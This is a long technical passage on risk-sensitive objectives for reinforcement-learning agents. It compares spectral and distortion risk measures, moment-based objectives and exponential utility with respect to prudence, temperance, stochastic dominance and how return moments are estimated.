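Lottery A pays 0 with probability 1/6 and 3 otherwise, while lottery B pays 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. A pays more than B only between the 1/6 and 2/3 quantiles, but the expected minimum of two draws puts 58% of its weight on that range. Eeckhoudt and colleagues calculate that this expected minimum is 25/12 for A and 23/12 for B, so a risk-averse agent that maximizes it picks A, the left-skewed lottery, whereas a prudent expected-utility agent picks B. They attribute the disagreement to A and B having the same first two ordinary moments but different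 second dual moments.

L-moments give the same explanation in more detail. The variances are equal, but λ₂ is 5/12 for A and 7/12 for B, so an agent's dislike of spread, as measured by λ₂, favours A. Its preference for positive asymmetry favours B, since λ₃ is −0.28 for A and +0.06 for B. With a quadratic spectrum, the agent prefers B only if the weight on λ₃ is more than half the weight on λ₂. Risk aversion limits that ratio to a third, so every risk-averse quadratic spectrum except the mean ranks A higher.

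CVaR ranks B above A only at levels below 1/3. At level 1/2, it is 2.00 for A and 1.67 for B. In pair C/D, where the temperate choice is C, CVaR ranks C above D only at levels below 1/4 or between 3/4 and 1. At level 1/2, it is −1 for C and −0.5 for D, because the worst half of C consists entirely of −1, while the worst half of D is mostly zeros.

The same calculation for the other common spectra gives these conditions:

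| Objective | Picks the prudent B | Picks the temperate C |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR or mean-CVaR | α below 1/3 | α below 1/4, or between 3/4 and 1 |
| Expected minimum of n draws | n of 4 or more | n of 5 or more |
| Exponential | k above about 2.9 | k above about 3.7 |
| Wang transform | β above about 0.54 | every β above 0 |
| Proportional hazard | every b below 1 | every b below 1 |

The row for the expected minimum covers whole numbers of draws from two up. With three draws, the measure is dually prudent but picks A, and with four, it is dually temperate but picks D. Mean-CVaR has the same thresholds as CVaR because the lotteries in each pair have equal means.

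The proportional hazard measure passes both tests at every setting, but it can fail when the large loss is rarer. Suppose the return again starts at 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the risk now adds 1 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 9 with probability 0.1. Taking the risk in the bad state gives −7 with probability 0.05 and 3 with probability 0.95. Taking it in the good state, as prudence requires, gives −6 with probability 0.05, 2 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.45. With b = 2/3, the measure prefers the imprudent choice, which it values at 1.64, to the prudent one, which it values at 1.57.

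Let q be the probability of the loss, which is 1/3 in pair A/B and 0.1 here. If the gain stays at 1 and the loss grows as q shrinks, the agent makes the prudent choice exactly when φ puts less than half of its weight between q/2 and (1 + q)/2. For CVaR at level α, this condition becomes α < q. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 therefore makes the imprudent choice whenever the loss in such a pair has a probability below 10%, even though designers typically choose a low level to guard against rare losses.

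As q tends to zero, the stretch of quantiles approaches the worse half of all returns. Every non-constant risk-averse spectrum puts more than half of its weight on that half, so for any such spectrum that is bounded, a rare enough loss leads to an imprudent choice.

### Wang and Wu's theorem

Wang and Wu prove a more general result, for the rank-dependent utility model that John Quiggin introduced in 1982. An agent of this kind first applies a utility function u to the return and then distorts the probabilities, so the model includes both expected utility and Yaari's dual theory. The theorem says that for any order n of 3 or more, such an agent respects nth-order stochastic dominance only if its objective is

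λ E[u(X)] + (1 − λ) min u(X), with λ between 0 and 1.

When λ is above zero, the derivatives of u must also alternate in sign up to order n. A slightly weaker condition applies where the last two derivatives do not exist. When λ is zero, only the worst outcome matters, and any increasing u works.

If u is linear, the objective is a distortion risk measure, and by the theorem it can guarantee prudence only if it has the form λ E[X] + (1 − λ) min X. All the spectra in the table fail, except at settings where they reduce to the mean. Applying a nonlinear utility function to the returns first does not solve the problem. For example, an agent that maximises the CVaR of the logarithm of its return still makes some imprudent choices, even though the logarithm is a prudent utility function.

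Earlier results left only the mean. *Coherent distortion risk measures and higher order stochastic dominances* (Bellini and Caperdoni, 2007) concluded that the mean is the only coherent distortion measure consistent with third-order dominance, and the later result covered smooth distortions. Wang and Wu consider returns with a lower bound and let the distortion jump, which adds mixtures of the mean and the minimum. The minimum respects dominance at every order because a dominant lottery can't have outcomes below the other lottery's worst one.

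Dominance at one order implies dominance at every higher order, so an agent that respects dominance at the third order or any higher order must also respect it at the second and third. For a linear u, the proof can therefore start from a φ that never increases.

Wang and Wu then build pairs of lotteries like the one with the rare loss, but add a third outcome that is worse than the others and has probability 1 − α in both lotteries. Any extra weight on the single worst outcome now falls on this shared outcome, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining returns make up the best share α. Within this share, the prudent choice raises the risk's outcomes and lowers the sure outcome by the same small amount. As the loss becomes rarer, the risk's outcomes fill the better half of the share and the sure outcome fills the worse half. The agent makes the prudent choice only if φ gives the better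 half at least as much weight as the worse half.

Since φ never increases, the two weights must be equal. This holds for every α, so φ is constant except possibly at the worst return. If u is curved, the proof shrinks the differences between the outcomes other than the shared one towards zero, so that u is nearly linear over the relevant range.

The second step, which deals with u, is to mix each lottery half and half with the lowest possible return. Wang and Wu note that both mixtures then have the same minimum, so the agent's ranking depends only on E[u(X)], which must respect dominance by itself.

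### The utility function changes with the policy

Another way to understand the failure is to find the utility function that a spectral measure resembles near a given return distribution, called its local utility. A formula in Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, provides it. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the policy's return, Q its quantile function, and μ the weights on different levels when the measure is written as a mixture of CVaRs. The function is

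h(z) = ∫₀¹ [ Q(α) + (1/α) min(z − Q(α), 0) ] μ(dα).

For a bounded spectrum, the expectation of h under F equals ρ(F), and under any other distribution G it is at most ρ(G). So if another policy has a higher expected h than the current one, it also has a higher ρ.

The slope of h follows from the term for a single level α. This term rises at rate 1/α while z is below Q(α), and is flat above it. The levels that contribute to the slope at z are thus the ones above F(z):

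h′(z) = ∫ (1/α) μ(dα), taken over α from F(z) to 1, = φ(F(z)).

The last step uses the relation between φ and μ that Moghimi and Ku give for smooth, bounded spectra. Differentiating ρ directly with respect to the distribution gives the same slope, so the result also covers the Wang transform, which is unbounded at the worst returns. If f is the density of the return, two more derivatives give

h″ = φ′(F) f and h‴ = φ″(F) f² + φ′(F) f′.

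Since φ′ is never positive for a spectral measure, h″ is never positive either, and the agent is risk averse whatever its return distribution. The sign of h‴, however, can depend on that distribution. Dual prudence makes the first term of h‴ non-negative, but the second term is negative wherever the density is rising, which for a bell-shaped distribution is the whole left side. In that region, the agent is locally prudent only where φ is curved enough to outweigh the rise in the density.

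The next table applies this to three spectra and four shapes of return distribution. The distribution with a long right tail is exponential, and the one with a long left tail is its mirror image.

| Returns | Expected minimum of 2 draws | Exponential, k = 5 | Wang, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | neutral everywhere | prudent everywhere | imprudent in the best 23% |
| Normal | imprudent in the worst 50% | imprudent in the worst 14% | prudent everywhere |
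| Long right tail | prudent everywhere | prudent everywhere | prudent everywhere |
| Long left tail | imprudent everywhere | imprudent in the worst 20% | imprudent in the best 55% |

With uniform returns, the density is flat, so local prudence and dual prudence coincide. With normal returns, the Wang transform has h′ proportional to e^(−βz/σ), the slope of an exponential utility function, so an agent with this objective is both prudent and temperate. Its aversion to a risk of fixed size is proportional to β/σ, so that aversion halves when the policy's standard deviation doubles.

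When returns have a long left tail, all three objectives are imprudent over some range. The exponential spectrum is dually prudent at every setting but is imprudent among the worst fifth of returns, where a designer who fears disasters would most want prudence. For CVaR, h is a straight line up to the α-quantile and flat above it, so there is no smoothly curved region to examine. The kink in h is at that quantile, which moves as the policy improves.

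For temperance, the relevant derivative is

h⁗ = φ‴(F) f³ + 3φ″(F) f f′ + φ′(F) f″.

Dual temperance fixes the sign of only the first term, so the agent's attitude also depends on the slope and curvature of the density. A designer who chooses φ before training therefore doesn't know which third- and fourth-order attitudes the agent will have near the policy it learns.

### The case for distortion measures

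Distortion measures cannot guarantee prudence, but they all respect first-order dominance, so they never rank a lottery above one that offers at least as high a return at every quantile. Wirch and Hardy (2006), in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, prove that a distortion measure is coherent if and only if its distortion is concave. Every distortion measure rises with better outcomes and scales and shifts with the returns, but coherence also requires the value of a sum of returns to be at least the sum of their values.

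Wirch and Hardy also show that a strictly concave distortion is necessary and sufficient for strict consistency with second-order dominance. CVaR's distortion isn't strictly concave, so CVaR may be indifferent between two policies when one dominates the other, but it never prefers the dominated one.

The second advantage is that the unit of reward doesn't matter. With the utility −e^(−x), an agent prefers a sure return of 1 to a coin flip between 0 and 3. Dividing all rewards by ten makes it take the coin flip. Power utilities avoid this problem, but adding a constant to every return can change their rankings. Only linear utilities keep the same rankings under both changes, and they are risk neutral. A spectral measure also keeps the same rankings under both and can still be risk averse, which is useful when rewards have an arbitrary scale.

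Dual prudence can also be an aim in its own right. It sometimes leads to the same choice as ordinary prudence. In an example from Eeckhoudt and colleagues, their third-order construction starts from equally spaced outcomes (1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4). The two resulting lotteries then have the same variance, and both kinds of prudence imply a preference for the same one. They also show that an investor who follows the dual theory never buys less of a risky asset when its returns improve, provided that the derivatives of g alternate in sign. Under expected utility, even a first-order improvement can reduce demand unless the utility function meets further conditions.

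Some evidence suggests that dual prudence is closer to how people behave. *Higher-Order Risk Attitudes for Non-Expected Utility* (2024) separates prudence that comes from how people treat probabilities from prudence that comes from how they value outcomes. In an experiment with 227 respondents, prudence from probabilities appeared for both gains and losses, while prudence from outcomes appeared only for losses, with people neutral for gains. The paper concludes that the prudence found in most earlier studies probably came from how people treat probabilities. If so, a designer who wants to imitate human caution has a reason to prefer a spectrum to a utility function, although this is a single experiment.

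### Objectives that do respect prudence

The simplest choice for a designer who wants ordinary prudence is expected utility with a prudent utility function, such as −e^(−x), scaled to suit the rewards.

Within the distortion family, only the mixture of the mean and the minimum ensures that the agent never makes an imprudent choice, but it often leaves the agent indifferent where one would want it to be prudent. For example, adding the same small chance of a return of −10 to lotteries A and B gives both the same minimum as well as the same mean, so the agent becomes indifferent between them. The weight on the worst outcome also stays the same however unlikely that outcome is, and an agent that learns from sampled episodes may never encounter it.

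Some objectives outside the distortion family are prudent and rank lotteries the same way whatever the unit of reward. One is the mean minus the downside semideviation, which is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2001 theorem by Ogryczak and Ruszczyński which implies that this objective respects third-order dominance. Its value is 1.48 for lottery A and 1.79 for lottery B. Replacing the square and square root with a cube and cube root gives an objective that respects fourth-order dominance. This version ranks C above D, whereas the version with squares gives them the same value.

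A related objective keeps the general form of CVaR but squares the shortfalls:

V(X) = max over t of { t − c √(E (t − X)₊²) }, with c > 1.

Without the square and the root, V would be CVaR at level 1/c. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) defines the same measure for losses and states that one lottery dominates another at third order exactly when it does at least as well on this measure at every level of risk aversion, which here means every c. One direction follows because, if X has a smaller average squared shortfall than Y below every threshold t, the expression in braces is higher for X at every t, and so is its maximum. With c = 2, V is 0.56 for A and 1.19 for B. When c is close to 1, the best t is above every possible return, so V depends only on the mean and variance, and the agent is indifferent between A and B.

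Dominance can also enter the problem as a constraint. Lakshmanan and colleagues maximise the mean of a portfolio while requiring it to dominate a benchmark. By definition, this requires a comparison at every threshold, but they prove that for second and higher orders it is enough to check the thresholds where the two shortfall curves have the same slope. Their numerical tests use a stock index as the benchmark and don't involve learned policies.

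Cen and colleagues turn dominance into a learning objective. Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, so there may be no policy that dominates all others, and they look instead for one that no other policy dominates by more than a small margin. The method compares a candidate policy X with the current policy Y through

Ω(X, Y) = max over η of { Fₖ(X; η) − Fₖ(Y; η) },

where Fₖ(X; η) is the average of (η − X)₊ᵏ⁻¹, up to a constant factor, and η covers a fixed range of thresholds. If Ω is negative, the candidate has the smaller average shortfall at every threshold in the range. At each step, the algorithm finds the threshold at which the candidate compares worst and adjusts the candidate to do better there. Once Ω is far enough below zero, the candidate becomes the new current policy, and the search ends when no such candidate turns up.

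Cen and colleagues tested this on a grid world in which an agent walks along a cliff and sometimes moves in a random direction. It receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling. They tuned the problem so that the short, risky route and the long, safe one had similar expected returns. Their method and a standard policy-gradient method reached almost the same average return (0.484 and 0.479), but the standard method's agent fell more often.

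This experiment used second-order dominance, so it demonstrates risk aversion rather than prudence, which requires k = 3. Cen and colleagues note that the worst threshold for k = 3 can still be found in time that grows almost in proportion to the number of samples, but that k = 4, which temperance requires, needs numerical approximation. Their convergence theorem is for k = 2 and assumes that the outcome is a concave function of the model's parameters. The argument fits problems in which the parameters don't affect the probabilities, such as supervised learning, better than reinforcement learning, where changing the policy changes how likely each return is.

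Some dominance-based objectives neither reward nor penalise prudence. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from an expert's behaviour and penalises violations of first-order dominance between the expert's returns and the learned policy's. Any agent that prefers more to less respects first-order dominance, even if it is risk-loving, so this penalty favours neither lottery in pair A/B or pair C/D.

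## Objectives built from mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis

A designer can also put skewness and kurtosis into the objective directly, as terms with their own weights:

J = μ − aσ² + bm₃ − cm₄.

Here μ is the mean return, σ² its variance, and m₃ and m₄ its third and fourth central moments. The weights a, b and c are positive or zero. Researchers in portfolio selection call this the mean-variance-skewness-kurtosis objective. In *Solving High-Order Portfolios via Successive Convex Approximation Algorithms*, Zhou and Palomar (2020) use it to decide how much to invest in each of many assets. They note that it approximates expected utility, because the first few terms of a utility function's Taylor series around the mean have the same form.

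Unlike a distortion risk measure, J can rank the prudent option higher in every pair used to define prudence. But with badly chosen weights, it can also rank less reward above more.

### Prudence and temperance under J

Lotteries A and B have the same mean and variance. The third central moment is −2.5 for A and +0.5 for B, and the fourth is 6.56 for A and 2.56 for B, so

J(B) − J(A) = 3b + 4c.

With c = 0, any positive b makes the agent take B, the prudent choice. C and D differ only in their fourth central moments, which are 1 and 4, so J(C) − J(D) = 3c. Any positive c therefore makes the agent take C, the temperate choice.

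The same calculation works for any sure loss k and any zero-mean risk ε. The prudent choice is better by

(3/2) b k E(ε²) − 2 c k E(ε³).

When c = 0, this is positive for every loss, every risk and every starting level, so the agent is prudent by Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's definition. For two independent zero-mean risks, the temperate choice is better by 3c E(ε₁²) E(ε₂²), which is positive when c > 0.

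However, a positive c can make the agent imprudent. Reversing the risk in pair A/B, so that it skews right, changes the advantage of the prudent choice to 3b − 4c, so the agent makes that choice only if b is more than 4c/3. A risk with a larger possible gain can require a larger b, so no fixed pair of positive weights makes the agent prudent for all risks. If no possible gain exceeds g, any b above 4cg/3 is enough.

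J sometimes needs its fourth-moment term to rank gambles as a prudent utility function does. In Brockett and Kahane's example, one of two gambles has the better mean, variance and skewness but the lower expected square-root utility. Without the fourth-moment term (c = 0), J is always higher for that gamble. Its fourth central moment is about 156, compared with 40 for the other gamble, so when a and b are small, a c of about 0.001 is enough to reverse the ranking.

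### Central or standardised moments

Zhou and Palomar use the terms skewness and kurtosis for m₃ and m₄, without the usual division by σ³ and σ⁴. This choice of definition matters a good deal for an agent.

Central moments depend on the unit of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the agent keeps the same preferences only if the designer also divides a by 10, b by 100 and c by 1,000.

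Standardised moments don't have this problem, but they don't reflect the scale of the returns. Suppose a policy returns 100 in 99% of episodes and a fixed lower amount in the rest. Its skewness is −9.85 and its kurtosis is 98, whether the shortfall is 0.01 or 1,000. With a weight of 1 on each, the two terms lower the objective by about 108 in either case.

Standardised skewness and kurtosis are also unstable when the variance is small. Suppose the return is 100 except for a 1% chance of 99.99. Changing 99.99 to 100.01 moves the skewness from −9.85 to +9.85. If the return is always 100, both measures are undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. An agent rewarded for standardised skewness can exploit this instability by making its return nearly certain and adding a tiny bonus with a small probability p. The skewness is then about 1/√p, however small the bonus.

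Some work uses standardised terms for a different purpose. *Moments Matter* (2026), for example, penalises skewness and kurtosis in the updates of PPO, a common training algorithm, mainly to make learning more stable.

### The local utility of J

When two lotteries have the same mean, J ranks them as an expected-utility agent with a fixed polynomial utility function would. If the means differ, the deviations are measured from different points, so J can rank the lotteries incorrectly.

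The local utility h of J near the policy's current return distribution shows how. Raising one outcome x changes its own deviation from the mean, but it also raises the mean and so changes every other deviation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On stochastic control problems with higher-order moments*, give the resulting slope for the jth central moment as

j(x − μ)ʲ⁻¹ − j mⱼ₋₁.

Write d for x − μ, the distance of an outcome above the mean. Adding up the terms of J gives

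h′ = 1 − 2ad + 3b(d² − σ²) − 4c(d³ − m₃),

and further derivatives give the conditions for each attitude.

| Local attitude | Condition at distance d above the mean |
|---|---|
| Prefers more to less | 1 − 2ad + 3b(d² − σ²) − 4c(d³ − m₃) ≥ 0 |
| Averse to risk | a − 3bd + 6cd² ≥ 0 |
| Prudent | b ≥ 4cd |
| Temperate | c ≥ 0 |

With c = 0, the third derivative of h is 6b everywhere. The sign of b therefore determines the third-order attitude regardless of the policy's return distribution, whereas with a spectral risk measure that attitude can change as the policy learns.

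The lower-order attitudes are less reliable. With c = 0, the agent seeks risk among outcomes more than a/(3b) above the mean, because there the reward for positive skewness outweighs the penalty on variance. A positive c can prevent this. The agent is averse to risk at every distance from the mean exactly when

3b² ≤ 8ac.

### When the agent prefers less

When c = 0, the slope of h at the mean is 1 − 3bσ². If b is more than 1/(3σ²), the slope is negative, and the agent gains by lowering its ordinary outcomes. This puts its rare good outcomes further above the mean, which raises the third moment.

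Suppose one policy returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. A second policy returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1, so it is never better and usually worse. Let a = b = 0.1 and c = 0.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Third central moment | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 11 | 2.0 | 9.00 | 72.0 | 8.30 |
| 0 or 11 | 1.1 | 10.89 | 95.8 | 9.59 |

The agent picks the second policy, even though its mean return is 0.9 lower and its variance is higher, because the third-moment term adds 2.4. An agent maximizing a distortion risk measure would not make this mistake, because all such measures respect first-order dominance.

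The other two weights can cause the same kind of failure among the best outcomes, because a penalty on variance or the fourth moment outweighs the gain in the mean once a return is high enough. If a and b are zero, for instance, the agent turns down a small chance of any bonus larger than about c^(−1/3), even if taking it has no downside.

If the returns have a known range, limiting the weights can prevent the agent from picking a dominated policy. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible return. With only a variance penalty of weight a, the agent never picks a dominated policy if aR is at most 1/2. Adding the third moment with weight b = 2a²/3 doubles this limit to 1.

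No choice of b and c allows a higher limit. To see why, consider a coin flip between the two ends of the range. Its third central moment is zero, so

J = R/2 − aR²/4 − cR⁴/16

when the lower end is 0. Once aR is above 1, raising the better outcome lowers J whatever b is.

A designer who wants all four attitudes to have the right sign throughout the range can use

b = 2a/(3R) and c = a/(6R²), with aR no more than 0.92.

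The second derivative of h is then −2a(1 − d/R)², which is never positive, and the third is never negative within the range. The slope of h is smallest at the best outcome, and the limit of 0.92 keeps it positive even for the least favourable distribution. Within this range, J never ranks a lottery above one that dominates it at first, second, third or fourth order. By Wang and Wu's theorem, the only distortion measures with this property are mixtures of the mean and the minimum.

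These weights are small. For returns between 0 and 10, a = 0.09 gives b = 0.006 and c = 0.00015. B then scores only 0.019 higher than A, so the agent would switch to A if A's mean were 0.02 higher. A designer who wants a stronger preference for skewness has to narrow the range of possible returns or accept that the agent may sometimes choose a dominated policy.

If the range of returns isn't known in advance, the slope h′ can still be checked after training. When 3b² ≤ 8ac, h′ falls as x rises, so checking it at the best return observed is enough. A negative value there means the agent would increase its objective by making its best episodes slightly worse.

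### Computing the moments

An agent can learn the moments of its return in much the same way as it learns the mean. With r for the next reward and G′ for the return from the next state, the return is G = r + γG′. Raising both sides to the nth power and expanding gives the recursion that Bennett, Zaheer and colleagues (2019), in *Incrementally Learning Functions of the Return*, use:

Gⁿ = Σ C(n, k) γᵏ rⁿ⁻ᵏ (G′)ᵏ, with k running from 0 to n.

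C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If Mₙ(s) is the average of Gⁿ from state s, and s′ is the next state, the third moment is

M₃(s) = E[r³ + 3γr²M₁(s′) + 3γ²rM₂(s′) + γ³M₃(s′)].

The first three terms involve only the reward and the lower moments, so their sum serves as the reward in an ordinary learning update. The agent can learn all the moments at once from the same experience. Moments are among the few statistics of the return that have such a recursion. The recursion evaluates a fixed policy but does not provide a way to improve it.

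Bennett and colleagues tested this on a cliff walk similar to the one in Cen and colleagues' experiment. The errors in their estimates of the first five moments shrank towards zero for a policy that keeps away from the edge. But they warn that errors in the lower moments bias estimates of the higher ones, which tend to be less accurate.

J needs central moments, which the agent has to calculate from the others:

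m₃ = M₃ − 3M₁M₂ + 2M₁³ and m₄ = M₄ − 4M₁M₃ + 6M₁²M₂ − 3M₁⁴.

These are small differences between large numbers. If we add 100 to every outcome of lottery B, m₄ is still 2.56, but M₄ is about 110 million. An error of one part in ten million in M₄ is then more than four times m₄. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks are spaced 8 apart at that size, which is too coarse to recover an m₄ of 2.56.

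Small errors in the mean are just as harmful. Suppose the reward is always 1 and γ is 0.99, so the return is exactly 100 and all its central moments are zero. If the agent overestimates the mean by 0.01 in every state, the recursion converges to a variance of about −1, which is impossible, and a third central moment of about +101. With b = 0.01, the error in the third moment alone adds about 1 to J.

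The agent can avoid most of the problem by working with deviations from the start. Let V(s) be its estimate of the mean, and let

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the error that ordinary learning methods already calculate at every step. The discounted sum of these errors is G − V(s). If V is correct, the moments of that sum are the central moments of the return, and the recursions become

m₃(s) = E[δ³ + 3γ²δσ²(s′) + γ³m₃(s′)]

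m₄(s) = E[δ⁴ + 6γ²δ²σ²(s′) + 4γ³δm₃(s′) + γ⁴m₄(s′)].

In the constant-reward example, δ is only −0.0001, and the resulting errors in the variance and third moment are negligible. An error in V that varies between states still matters, but the large numbers no longer magnify it.

### Exponential utility

Exponential utility accounts for all the moments with a single parameter k. Its certainty equivalent (the equally good sure return) is

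−(1/k) ln E(e^(−kX)) = μ − (k/2)σ² + (k²/6)m₃ − (k³/24)κ₄ + …

The quantities on the right are the cumulants of the return. The first three are the mean, the variance and the third central moment. The fourth, κ₄, is m₄ − 3σ⁴, which is zero for a normal distribution. The designer can choose k but can't set the weights separately. If the weight on variance is a, the weight on the third central moment must be 2a²/3 and the weight on κ₄ must be a³/3.

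Other utility functions imply different weights. In the Taylor series of logarithmic utility around the mean, scaled so that the mean has weight 1, m₃ has weight 4a²/3 and m₄ has weight 2a³. The weight on m₃ is thus twice what it is under exponential utility with the same aversion to variance.

The designer gives up control of the weights but gets an objective that is always prudent and temperate and never picks a dominated policy. These guarantees depend on keeping the whole series. With k = 2, the certainty equivalent of lottery A is 0.89, but the four terms above add up to −1.04, which is below A's worst outcome.

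Including every central moment isn't enough either, if they replace the cumulants. Wang and colleagues study the objective

μ − (1/k) E(e^(−k(X − μ))) + 1/k,

whose expansion has the same weights but uses m₄ in place of κ₄, and likewise the central moments of all higher orders. The slope of its local utility is 1 + e^(−kd) − E(e^(−k(X − μ))). This is negative at the mean if the last term is above 2, so an agent with widely spread returns can still gain by lowering ordinary outcomes.

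Exponential utility can change a policy considerably. On the cliff walk, Bennett and colleagues compared a safe policy with a risky one that takes a shorter route along the edge. The risky policy had the higher mean return, −1.30 against −1.45. But with k = 1, the certainty equivalents implied by their estimates are −1.98 for the risky policy and −1.53 for the safe one.

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, base two learning algorithms on a recursion from a 1975 paper by Porteus. In their example, which uses a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can stay safe and receive nothing, or take a reward of 1 with a 1% chance of entering a state worth −100. A risk-neutral agent takes the reward, but under the recursion with risk-aversion parameter k = 0.1, that action is worth −47.6 and the safe one is worth 0.

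Most of this penalty comes from the third and fourth cumulants. The next state is worth −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the certainty equivalent of that lottery is −54.0. The mean contributes −1.0, the variance −5.0, the third cumulant −16.2 and the fourth −38.8. These add up to −60.9, and the higher-order terms add back 6.9. When losses are rare and severe, a single parameter can therefore imply a very strong aversion to negative skewness and heavy tails, even if the variance penalty looks mild.

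Thoppe and colleagues equate the solution of the recursion with the exponential utility of the whole discounted return. The two generally differ when γ is below 1, because the recursion takes an average and then raises it to the power γ, whereas the utility of the whole return requires raising each value to the power γ before averaging.

### Results from portfolio selection

In portfolio selection, the main difficulty with J has been maximizing it. Zhou and Palomar describe the third and fourth central moments as non-convex functions of the amounts invested, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Their method solves a series of easier convex problems, each approximating the original near the current portfolio. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, but this point may not be the best portfolio.

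Only the third moment can make the problem non-convex. *Convex scalarizations of the mean-variance-skewness-kurtosis problem in portfolio selection* (Steenkamp, 2023) shows that the fourth central moment is convex, because it is an average of fourth powers of a linear function. It also proves that the whole problem is convex when b ≤ √(8ac/3), so any local optimum is then a global one. The same condition makes the agent averse to risk at every distance from the mean. About 59% of all non-negative weights a, b and c that add up to at most 1 satisfy it.

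*Native higher-order optimization with entropy quantum computing* (2026) uses weights of 8, 1, 0.3 and 0.1 on the four moments in a test problem with 35 assets. These weights meet the convexity condition, since 3b² is 0.27 and 8ac is 0.80. The holdings must be whole numbers from 0 to 3, which makes the problem hard again, but convexity still provides a bound on the best possible value. The best solution found was within 2.7% of that bound.

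This convexity doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning in general. A portfolio's return is a weighted sum of asset returns whose probabilities stay fixed, whereas changing a policy changes the probabilities of its returns. With N assets, Zhou and Palomar's formula for the fourth moment needs a table of N⁴ entries, or 100 million for 100 assets. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this table, because an agent observes a single return per episode and can calculate moments directly from those returns.

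Wang and colleagues recount a 1995 result by Konno and Suzuki that the set of best attainable combinations of mean, variance and skewness is not concave. Maximising a weighted sum of these moments can therefore miss good compromises where the set curves inwards, whatever the weights. Constraints can reach them, but the result can depend on which moments the designer constrains. Minimising variance for a given mean and skewness doesn't always lead to the same portfolio as maximising skewness for a given mean and variance.

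Whether the extra moments improve results depends on the problem. *Yau's Affine-Normal Descent for Large-Scale Unrestricted Higher-Moment Portfolio Optimization* (2026) compares portfolios based on all four moments with mean-variance ones, using five-minute data on Chinese shares. The four-moment portfolios weren't better in every case. Higher moments mattered most when the investor's required return was high enough to restrict the choice of portfolio but not extreme.

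### Time inconsistency and equilibrium strategies

An agent that maximises J may later prefer a different action from the one it planned. Suppose a draw pays 11 with probability 0.1, and if it fails, the agent can choose between 1 and 0. With a = b = 0.1 and c = 0, the best plan before the draw is to choose 0 after a failure, which gives J = 9.59 instead of 8.30. Once the draw has failed, no uncertainty remains, so the agent prefers 1. This change in preference, called time inconsistency, arises because J measures deviations from a mean that changes as the agent learns more. Time inconsistency rules out ordinary dynamic programming for J.

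One response is to treat the agent at each moment as a separate player in a game. In an equilibrium strategy, no player can do better by changing its own action, given what the later players will do. In the example, the later player chooses 1, so the equilibrium avoids the dominated plan.

Wang and colleagues work out such strategies for an investor who trades continuously between a safe and a risky asset until a fixed date. Interest rates, expected returns and volatility may change over time, but only in ways known in advance. In the equilibrium they find, the amount invested in the risky asset doesn't depend on current wealth. Final wealth is therefore normally distributed, so its odd central moments are all zero. As a result, b has no effect on the strategy, whether the investor likes or dislikes skewness.

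The fourth-moment weight does matter, because the fourth central moment of a normal distribution is 3σ⁴ and so acts as a further penalty on spread. In the notation used here, the investor holds the mean-variance amount multiplied by

(1 + 4.5cs/a³)^(−1/3),

where s is the square of the risky asset's expected excess return per unit of volatility, added up over the remaining time. With a ratio of 0.5 per year and four years to go, s is 1. If c equals a³, the investor starts with 57% of the mean-variance amount and approaches the full amount as the date draws near.

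With standardised moments, the weights on skewness and kurtosis have no effect. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3 whatever its variance, so changing the amount invested doesn't change either one. Wang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Equilibrium strategies for stochastic control problems with higher-order moments*, prove that the mean-variance strategy remains an equilibrium in this market exactly when the added terms are constant across the relevant normal distributions. A penalty on κ₄ also meets this condition, since κ₄ is zero for all of them.

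Wang and colleagues suggest why an investor might not favour positive skewness. For a given mean and variance, a more positively skewed return usually has a lower median or a lower most likely value. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has a median of 0.69, while its mirror image about the mean has a median of 1.31. An investor who cares about the typical result may prefer the mirror image, despite its long left tail. However, they regard their own result as a mathematical consequence of the model, not of this preference. If the weight on the mean depends on wealth, for instance, the argument no longer holds and b may matter.

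Wang, Liu and Wei give two cases in which b matters. In the first, wealth is exposed to random shocks in proportion to its size, even without any investment in the risky asset. A preference for positive skewness can make the investor take more risk than a mean-variance investor would, though the paper's conditions for an equilibrium imply that this preference can at most double the exposure. In the second, the expected return or volatility of the risky asset is itself random, so final wealth need not be normal. The strategy has no simple formula in this case, but they prove that a unique equilibrium exists when the objective contains the mean, variance and third central moment.

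The irrelevance of b thus depends on smooth trading and predictable market conditions. Most reinforcement learning problems have discrete steps, sudden losses and actions that depend on the state, so their returns are rarely normally distributed and b will usually affect an equilibrium policy.

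## How learned return distributions misstate skewness and kurtosis

Every objective so far treats the return distribution as known. In practice an agent has to estimate it, and skewness and kurtosis depend most on the rare, extreme returns that the agent estimates worst. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) splits the error in a learned mean into three parts, and a similar split works for other features of the distribution. Projection error comes from storing a distribution in a limited number of parameters. Sampling error comes from seeing only some of the possible rewards and transitions. Function-approximation error comes from a network that doesn't match its training target. More data reduces sampling error but not projection error.

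### Two ways to store a distribution

The distributional Bellman equation is a recursion that links the return distribution at one state to those at the next. To use it, an agent takes its current estimate of the distribution at each possible next state, scales it by γ, shifts it by the reward and mixes the results according to their probabilities. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) notes that the number of possible outcomes may grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the agent can't keep the exact mixture for long. After every update, it therefore replaces the mixture with a nearby distribution of a simpler form, a step called projection.

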